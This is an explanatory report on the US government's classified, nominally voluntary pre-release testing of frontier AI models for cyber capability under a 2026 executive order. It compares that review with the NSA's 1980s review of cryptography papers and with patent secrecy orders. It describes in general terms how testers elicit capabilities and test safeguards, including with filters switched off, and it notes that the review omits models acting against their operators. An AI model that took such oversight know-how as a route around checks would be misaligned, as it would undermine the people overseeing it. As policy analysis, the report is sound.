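# What informal classified pre-deployment review of frontier AI models can and cannot catch

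## What is the informal classified review of frontier AI models?

In the informal classified review of frontier AI models, US government agencies test the most capable AI systems before their developers release them. The review took its present form in 2026 and depends entirely on one section of an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June that year. The agencies measure models against a secret benchmark, and developers take part nominally by choice. The White House has shared the working rules with selected companies but not with the public.

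### Frontier models and how testers examine them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States, followed by Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers.

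Pre-deployment review means testing by someone outside the developer's own team before release. Because a general-purpose model has no single use, testers must choose which dangers to look for. In a cyber test, they might ask the model to find an unknown flaw in software and write a program that exploits it. They count how many such tasks it completes. They also try to bring out the most the model can do (elicitation), because a model that fails with a bare instruction may succeed with better tools and more attempts.

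Safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks, need to be tested separately from the model's raw ability. Testers leave the safeguards on and look for a way around them, but often switch them off when measuring raw ability. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2026, when it gave two frontier models internet access and turned off key filters against cyber misuse, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

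Before anyone can act on a test score, someone must set a threshold and decide what happens to a model that crosses it. Much of the debate about the American arrangement is about those two decisions.

### The NSA and CAISI

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes, spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's own communications. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Its staff routinely look for flaws in software, so they have a basis for judging whether a model can hack in new ways or just hacks quickly. The agency also stands to gain from the models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff access to the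 most advanced models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, is the civilian counterpart. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and succeeded the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute. Its task is to assess advanced models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, an article on the financial site Value The Markets.

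The same site reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The directive is not public. In June 2026 a member of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, about reports of such an instruction. The letter is good evidence that the reports were circulating and that a senator took them seriously, but it does not confirm them. If the reports are accurate, the government stopped publishing its evaluations in the same month that it began classified testing.

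### From voluntary agreements to an executive order

In 2024 NIST made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was still in force at the time. Trump rescinded it on his first day in office in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration presented itself as an opponent of AI regulation.

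The White House's attitude changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security flaws in software, and withheld it from public use. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and the White House was weighing an executive order. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach.

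The announcement soon went offline. Its web address first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's home page, according to a Reuters story that ARY News carried as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Reuters could not establish why the announcement was removed, and the department did not immediately answer its questions.

Trump planned to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May, but the ceremony was cancelled a few hours beforehand after one of his top advisers and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026). He signed the order on 2 June.

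### What Section 3 of the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages of the Federal Register. Most of it is about defending government computers. Section 2 also creates a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which the White House announced in July as GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse has no part in the review of models, which Section 3 covers.

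Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They are the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA director, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST. The text does not name CAISI, which had the agreements with the companies and the experience of testing their models.

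The first task is to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. As the order describes it, this one covers only cyber capabilities. It does not cover help with biological weapons, which falls within CAISI's remit, or the chance that a model acts against its operators' wishes.

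The agencies also have to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order says the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or finding that a particular model has passed it. The usual reading is that the director designates models, but on either reading the director controls which models the review covers.

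Observers also disagree about how much of this is secret. The order applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) treats the threshold as classified too. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the records, argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that only the benchmarking methodology is to be classified. The difference has had little practical effect for outsiders, because the government has published neither the threshold nor the methodology. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and lets them decide when that is.

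The rest of the procedure is a "voluntary framework" that the departments had to design with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before public release, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a three-day review would satisfy the order.

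During that time the government owes the developer confidentiality, cybersecurity, precautions against insiders, respect for intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The order has no provision for telling the public about the result.

The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, which are organisations that receive a covered frontier model before general release. The stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Early access is meant to give defenders time to find and fix software flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Under Section 2, the government should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order contains no criteria for choosing one partner over another.

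At the end of Section 3, the president directs that nothing in the section be construed to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found this clause oddly placed, since the same section creates what a mandatory regime would need, a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That may be too generous to the benchmark, because nobody outside the process can check whether it can measure this.

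Section 3 also contains nothing on what should follow a bad result. The government gets access, runs its tests and helps to pick the early users, but there is no step at which an official approves or refuses a model. The Congressional Research Service identified other gaps soon after the signing: developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find what matters.

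### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 3 August 2026 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". CBS News got the same confirmation but no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with company staff at the White House. Nolan reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, but a source familiar with the matter told her that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself.

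No official document shows what the framework contains. The fullest description comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several anonymous people who had been briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." The government keeps each model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions as close to release as possible, which makes sense because further training can change what a model can do.

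If this description is accurate, the framework has departed from the order. The order determines coverage by comparing a model's cyber capability score with a threshold. The reported definition is broader because it refers to national security risk in general, but narrower because it excludes every open model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Nobody can recall the model after that, so only a review before release could prevent its spread. The sources told Axios that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Officials told the companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal report *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

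Another reported term would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the term would cover a company's use of its own unreleased models, which earlier proposals for AI oversight mostly missed. The wording reported in the press is not detailed enough to confirm this reading.

Few people have described the framework under their own names. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in the 7 August issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). An anonymous source in the same issue said the companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

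The White House has chosen to keep the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmark, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication, as Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House official who confirmed the framework's completion conceded this, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". "Classified" therefore describes the test and perhaps the threshold, while the rules about who submits what, and when, are unclassified but unpublished.

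Several groups have pressed the government to disclose details of the review. In August members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to provide, within 30 days, an unclassified account of the standards it uses to restrict advanced models and the legal authorities it relies on. Protect Democracy filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government offices on 1 September. On 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the framework. That month, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked for its publication in a letter that Semafor obtained.

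In response to the lawsuit, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had handed over 132 pages by mid-September. Protect Democracy passed them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found almost all of the text blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the pages revealed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the correspondence. The framework was still not public on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not establish which models it covers or whether it rules out sharing them with foreign governments.

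The Information reported the most recent development in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy and the administration had reached an agreement over the records in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined in writing to produce key documents. There is no confirmed report that the framework was published between that refusal and early December.

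### The report of rejected models

On 6 December 2026 Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which the user interstice (2026) reposted on the discussion forum LessWrong. The article is mainly about the administration's request that companies pause AI research related to encryption, but a short passage covers the review. Axios reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which makes the process in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". It also reports that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models."

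Axios cites no source for that sentence, not even an anonymous one, and gives no names, dates, reasons or exact number. In the headline comment on the repost, interstice attributes the rejections to the NSA, but the article attributes them to "the administration", which could mean the Commerce Department or the White House. Some of the "several" rejections may already be public. The context suggests that others are not, since the passage is about unreleased models and a regime that officials keep "under wraps", but a reader cannot tell how many.

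The public cases have better support. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, a reference to the June action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress reproduces statements about GPT-5.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. By OpenAI's own account, then, it held back a finished product because the government asked it to, five weeks before the framework existed. This makes the December report plausible but does not establish that officials have turned down any other model.

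The government could "reject" a model without violating the letter of Section 3(c), which disclaims licensing. Section 3(c) only bars reading Section 3 as a power to require permission. It doesn't remove powers that the government holds under other laws, such as the export-control rules that the Commerce Department used in June, or stop an official from asking a company to wait. A "rejected" model might therefore be one whose developer agreed to wait, or one that the government blocked under a different law. The disclaimer does rule out a refusal based on Section 3 alone, but nobody can say whether one has occurred without knowing the cases.

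### Why the review is informal although an order underlies it

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds the agencies, but it can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over them. Executive Order 14409 names no statute for its review. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without invoking a statute that grants this power or getting a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The order therefore formalises the government's side of the arrangement by naming officials and setting a deadline for designing it, but developers can choose whether to submit a model.

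The review under Section 3 lacks most features of a formal evaluation, which would have a public legal mandate, stated criteria, deadlines, reasons and recourse. Its benchmark is secret, and officials can choose whether to share an assessment. The 30-day limit is the closest thing to a deadline, but the order sets no consequence for exceeding it. Section 5 includes the standard clause that an executive order creates no right enforceable against the United States in court, so a developer unhappy with the NSA director's finding cannot use the order to challenge it.

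Critics from different camps think the review can no longer accurately be called "voluntary". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the order a de facto involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress agrees and is the most explicit about the cause. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, every other developer had reason to treat a request as more than a request.

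The lawyer's reading in Just Security is about what the government may compel, while these critics are concerned with what a company will risk. Altman's statement supports the critics, since OpenAI changed its launch plans in response to a request. It is weaker evidence about motive. OpenAI has not said it acted out of fear of being treated as Anthropic was, and the Center infers that link from the two weeks between the events.

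## What did the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers achieve?

The NSA has run a nominally voluntary review of other people's work before. For about a decade from 1981, it invited academics to submit their papers on cryptography, the science of codes, for prepublication review. The participants left a good account of how the system began and worked, but recorded much less about what it accomplished.

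### The collision of 1977

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography belonged almost entirely to governments. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older codes, two people have to agree on a secret key before exchanging messages. In a public-key system, each person has a published key and a private one. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key can unlock it.

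Diffie and Hellman had no fully workable scheme. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found one the following year, named RSA after their initials. The computer scientist Susan Landau explained to mathematicians in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* (1983) that RSA works because a computer can quickly find two large prime numbers and multiply them, but recovering the primes from a hundred-digit product was then practically impossible.

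In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included several cryptography papers. Meyer claimed that such papers fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons, and that authors and the IEEE might face prosecution. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in Stanford's alumni magazine, quotes his closing warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." Reporters at *Science* soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

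Rivest temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal, but advised Hellman to speak in place of his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, whom the university would find harder to defend. The students stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed researchers. The NSA's own history of the period, once Top Secret and now partly declassified, also says that Meyer acted on his own, but adds that the agency was already considering using the arms rules to stop publication and that Meyer had been pushing the idea internally. The committee also found that the vagueness of the rules was itself bad for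 research. Hellman had run into this problem before the letter arrived, when he asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid and they would not tell him.

### How Inman arrived at a voluntary system

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became NSA director the month Meyer wrote his letter. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. Inman tried legislation first, and the agency's lawyers drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with five-year prison terms for violators. The NSA history calls the bill "basically dead on arrival", because both Congress and the Carter White House wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over technology.

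Inman also went to see the academics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he remembered as "a dialogue of the deaf", until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues to suppose that the admiral was telling the truth about the danger. They then began to discuss compromises. But nobody on the faculty's side could check whether he was telling the truth, and this remained a weakness of everything that followed.

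In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that others feared the government had too much power over cryptology outside government, but "my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). But the Justice Department found in an internal memorandum that using the arms rules against scientists' papers would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. The memorandum did not bind the government, as Pierce (1984) pointed out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, so the rules remained a threat to researchers.

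The NSA had more influence over grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American basic research, sent the NSA cryptography proposals for comment but kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss NSA funding instead. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the NSF funded both researchers anyway. But Adleman's award required him to show the NSF any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated milder terms for Rivest.

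### How the system worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They had not asked for security clearances, so they had never seen the secret evidence. They assumed as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed, and in January 1981 they approved a two-year trial of voluntary review.

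The NSA would first consult the technical societies and announce which research areas it wanted to review. An author working in one of those areas could then send a manuscript to the agency while also submitting it to a journal. NSA staff would read it and return it promptly. They could ask the author to change or delete passages, delay the paper, or not publish it, and were supposed to explain their requests "to the extent feasible".

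An author who disagreed with the NSA could take the dispute to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. According to Landau, the members would hold top security clearances, and the NSA did not have to follow their advice. Authors did not have to follow it either, and the system did not penalize them for declining to submit a paper or refusing every change. Journals could also ignore the NSA. Pressure came from outside the system, because the arms rules remained in force and the NSA had told the study group that it might still ask Congress for compulsory review.

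The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, encouraged authors to submit papers but never checked whether they had. MIT was already sending all its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to colleagues for comment.

On paper, cryptography authors had more protection than Executive Order 14409 gives AI developers. The NSA had to name its areas of interest and give at least some reasons, and an author could get a hearing from people the NSA had not chosen.

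### Inman's case and Davida's dissent

Inman argued that open research could hurt the NSA by revealing weaknesses in American codes and by alerting foreign governments to weaknesses in their own, which the NSA was quietly exploiting. Codes also stay in use for a long time. Wallerstein reports that the agency was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030, while some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War. A theoretical advance could therefore shorten the life of systems that the government could not replace quickly.

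Hellman, once one of the NSA's harshest critics, voted for the system. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the only member to vote against it. The government had briefly placed his own encryption device under a secrecy order. In a minority report, he argued that reviewers could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies to actual code systems. He also expected a voluntary system to be a step towards a compulsory one. He thought the NSA should protect its position "in the old-fashioned way", by knowing more about codes than anyone else.

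Davida argued more broadly that the country had more to lose from weak private codes than from strong foreign ones. Landau gives an example from 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain using information from unencrypted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. An NSF advisory panel sided with Davida in July 1981, calling the system "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research.

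Decades later, Inman had come to largely agree with this view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how soon the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' and the government's information. He had been slow to see the commercial need because, in the 1970s, the only buyers of encryption he knew of besides governments were drug dealers. The NSA reviewers' expertise in codes did not make them good judges of what society would gain from a paper.

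### What the counts show

In the two early counts that survive, the NSA raised concerns about roughly one paper in twenty. Wallerstein wrote in 1982 that the agency had handled about 46 papers and considered two of them relevant to national security, and that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau put the number of papers at 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Neither author names the two papers or describes what the agency wanted changed.

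Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. The NSA would no longer give exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request. The NSA history also says that the agency made few requests and authors could easily meet most of them.

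Wallerstein estimated that a few dozen researchers were publishing fewer than 100 cryptography papers a year. If the review system had been running for a year to eighteen months when he counted 46 submissions, the NSA may have been reading a third to a half of the field's papers, or more. That would be impressive coverage for a voluntary system, but the figure is rough, and no similar estimate exists for the years when the field grew fastest.

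The small number of objections is also hard to interpret. The papers may have been harmless, or the NSA may have held back because researchers would soon have stopped submitting papers to a stricter reviewer. Researchers may have left out sensitive material before submitting, and NSA staff may have overlooked some of what remained. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what in each paper worried the agency and whether foreign governments later used it, and the NSA had good reason to keep both secret.

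Even a lack of visible damage wouldn't prove that the reviewers had judged well. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that open cryptography did less harm than he had feared, mainly because few people outside governments adopted it for many years. A paper could therefore have contained what the NSA was worried about without harming the agency.

Davida and the NSF panel had predicted that research would suffer. In the first two years, cryptology proposals to the NSF grew by ten per cent, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science, although Landau thought it too early to draw conclusions. In 1988 she reported that the fears of suppression had not come true, but that some computer scientists still found even voluntary submission chilling. Growth in proposals is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because it would not show whether researchers had quietly dropped a topic.

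The review most clearly benefited the NSA by giving it information about its competitors' work, which, as Landau remarked, was far easier to follow when they mailed it in themselves. The agency also built better relations with academics and started its own programme of unclassified research grants, to which Hellman was one of the first to apply. These achievements were real, but they don't show that the review stopped dangerous papers.

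In 1984 Pierce declared the voluntary system a failure and proposed a law providing for limited review. Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein had identified three conditions the system depended on: a small community of researchers who mostly knew one another, an expert reviewer, and few problem papers. The first condition disappeared as the field grew.

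### What got past the reviewers

The NSA could review only what people were willing to send. Wallerstein reports that the agency's greatest worry was a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that might slip through the system. The agency also disliked authors submitting a paper to it and to a journal at the same time, because the journal's reviewers would then have the paper before the NSA had finished reviewing it.

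The best-documented miss happened before the voluntary system existed, when the NSA reviewed the grant proposal under which Rivest went on to develop RSA. According to the NSA history, "the wording was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", and the NSA returned the proposal to the NSF without comment. Lack of expertise is unlikely to have been the problem, since government cryptologists already knew the technique and regarded it as secret. But a proposal describes what researchers hope to do, and Rivest and his colleagues had not yet found their result. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 readers wrote to MIT for the technical report.

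By the NSA's standards, its reviewers should have caught RSA, which later came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. If they had recognised its importance and blocked the grant, they might have delayed that protection. The agency's history records only failures to catch important research, not any useful research that reviewers wrongly blocked.

In 1989 a paper by Merkle became public despite an NSA objection. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had designed several fast methods of encrypting data in software. Xerox showed his paper to the NSA before publication. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But copies had already gone out to reviewers, and one reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted the paper to an internet discussion group that July. The government did not prosecute Gilmore, and Merkle presented the work at a cryptography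 conference the following year.

In this case the NSA noticed the paper and persuaded the company that owned the work, but it failed because it had no control over people who had never agreed to the arrangement. It had seen the same danger in simultaneous review. The case also shows that an author's freedom to refuse may matter little when an employer with government contracts makes the decision.

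### How long secrecy delayed public-key cryptography

Reviewers might count even a temporary delay as a success, and the history of public-key cryptography gives some idea of how long one might last. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered public-key cryptography first. The lecture slides *The Crypto Wars* credit James Ellis and Clifford Cocks with inventing it in 1970, under the name "non-secret encryption". More exactly, Ellis showed in 1970 that such a system was possible, Cocks found a method essentially the same as RSA in 1973, and their colleague Malcolm Williamson found an equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in 1974.

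GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but academics caught up without a leak. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea six years after Ellis, and RSA appeared four years after Cocks's discovery. The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. Secrecy therefore gave the two governments a lead of only a few years, although it kept the original inventors' role hidden for more than two decades.

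Those few years are not necessarily typical. People outside government know about this case because academics repeated the discovery and GCHQ eventually confirmed its own. If other secret findings have never been repeated, they may still be secret. The academics also did not know that a solution existed. A researcher whom the NSA asks to withhold a paper already has the result, as do any colleagues who have read it, so suppressing a finding then is probably harder.

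### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The disputes over cryptography contributed to a broader debate about secrecy in science. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes one result, a 1982 Academy review that concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American security. In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

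The directive applies to fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results must remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research of this kind, the government must classify the work. It may not restrict unclassified research unless a statute provides for it.

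This rule makes an agency take responsibility for a formal decision when it might otherwise rely on vague warnings like those that unsettled researchers in 1977. It did not end the voluntary review of cryptography papers, which was not a restriction because authors could refuse it. It also left the export laws in place.

NSDD-189 offers developers of frontier AI models little protection. Its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development, and its limits on government restrictions apply to work that the government funds. Most of AI companies' private work falls outside it, including the encryption research that the administration asked them to pause in 2026.

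## What do secrecy orders on private inventions show?

The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers ran alongside a compulsory system that still operates. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application, even when no public money went into it. George Davida, who cast the only vote against voluntary review, had received one of these secrecy orders. The Act is a useful comparison because it gives secret technical review a legal basis and the government counts the orders it issues.

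### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention. The description must be full enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention, so a patent on a weapon tells readers how to build it. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, recounts that this risk led the government to issue its first secrecy orders in the First World War and more in the Second. By 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan that would have ended the wartime orders and released the inventions, so Congress authorized secrecy orders in peacetime as well.

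Examiners at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies supply. The most recent readable edition, from 1971, includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components would "bring about a unique result or results". The government released a 2009 edition with almost everything blacked out, so inventors cannot find out what the current list covers. Nestor also found nothing in the standard application form, or in the regulation it cites, that explains what might count as a threat.

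The threshold for a secrecy order depends on who owns the invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner for Patents must show a private application to the defence agencies if publication "might" harm national security. An agency can demand an order only if it believes publication "would" harm national security. If the government has a property interest in the invention, "might" is enough for an order.

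On the military side, the Defense Technology Security Administration passes applications to the armed services and defence agencies through an online system and returns a collective recommendation, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. The Commissioner must issue a secrecy order if an agency asks for one. Everyone who reads a private application at a defence agency must sign a dated acknowledgement. A Patent Office official told Congress in 1980 that this ensured agencies would use the information only to administer the Act. Even so, the Act provides compensation if the government uses an invention it has made secret.

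USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes three types of order. The mildest restricts exports but lets the inventor use the technology widely and seek patents in certain friendly countries. Another requires the inventor to handle the material like any other classified information. A general order forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, but often comes with a permit that relaxes the ban.

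Each type of order covers the invention in any form, so an inventor cannot publish it in an article either. Inventors who have already described their work to an American in the United States must warn that person about the order. If they have told a foreigner, they must report that person's name to the Patent Office and must not tell them about the order. A violation can bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and the inventor may lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

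An order lasts one year, but the defence agency can renew it any number of times by finding that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime or a declared national emergency, the order continues without renewal. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift an order, but the office forwards the request to the defence agency for decision, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce only after the agency refuses, and has 60 days to do so. The office expects only about five requests a year to lift an order, and another twenty to change its terms or permit a disclosure.

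These protections are weak, but they come from a statute. An inventor gets notice of the order and of each renewal, a fixed period for appeal and a right to claim compensation. Executive Order 14409 provides none of these to an AI developer that delays a model at the government's request.

### How many inventions the government keeps secret

The figures below for fiscal years 2020 to 2024 come from *Invention Secrecy Activity*, where the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, collects the Patent Office's counts. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September. "Private inventors" means people whose inventions the government neither paid for nor owns.

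| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The 2025 row rests on weaker sources. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives the number of orders in force and the number on private inventors. The unsigned web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since it first appeared, gives the numbers of new and lifted orders. Adding the 102 new orders to the Federation's 2024 total and subtracting the 30 lifted gives 6,543, the number in force, so the figures are at least consistent.

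The Federation's table does not include the number of applications that examiners screened. In 2025 a union of patent examiners and a union of weather service staff put the number of applications at about 600,000 a year. At that volume, about one application in 5,900 led to a secrecy order in 2025, compared with one in 1,700 in 2024. About one in 33,000 led to an order on a private inventor in 2025. The unions also said that only about 50 applications a year lead to an order, which roughly matches the figure for 2020 but not for any of the last three years.

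The jump in secrecy orders in 2024 seems to have come from work by the military and its contractors. The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of the 356 orders, and the number the Defense Department issued for classified material rose from 8 to 94. None was imposed on a private inventor, if the Patent Office recorded them correctly.

Older figures include the number of applications referred to the defence agencies, which the recent ones leave out. Rene Tegtmeyer, then assistant commissioner for patents, gave them at hearings in 1980, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). In fiscal 1979, he said, the office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them, about one in 22, to the agencies. The agencies asked for 243 orders, but 200 of those applications had arrived with classification markings. The other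 43 orders, fewer than one per hundred applications that the agencies saw, depended on the reviewers' judgement. A Patent Office official described a similar pattern in the mid-1980s, with some 6,000 referrals out of 125,000 applications and about 150 orders.

Examiners thus referred applications broadly, and the agencies released most of them without a secrecy order. That is a sensible design if the first look is quick and a miss is worse than an unnecessary referral. It also means that most unnecessary referrals do little more than delay an inventor.

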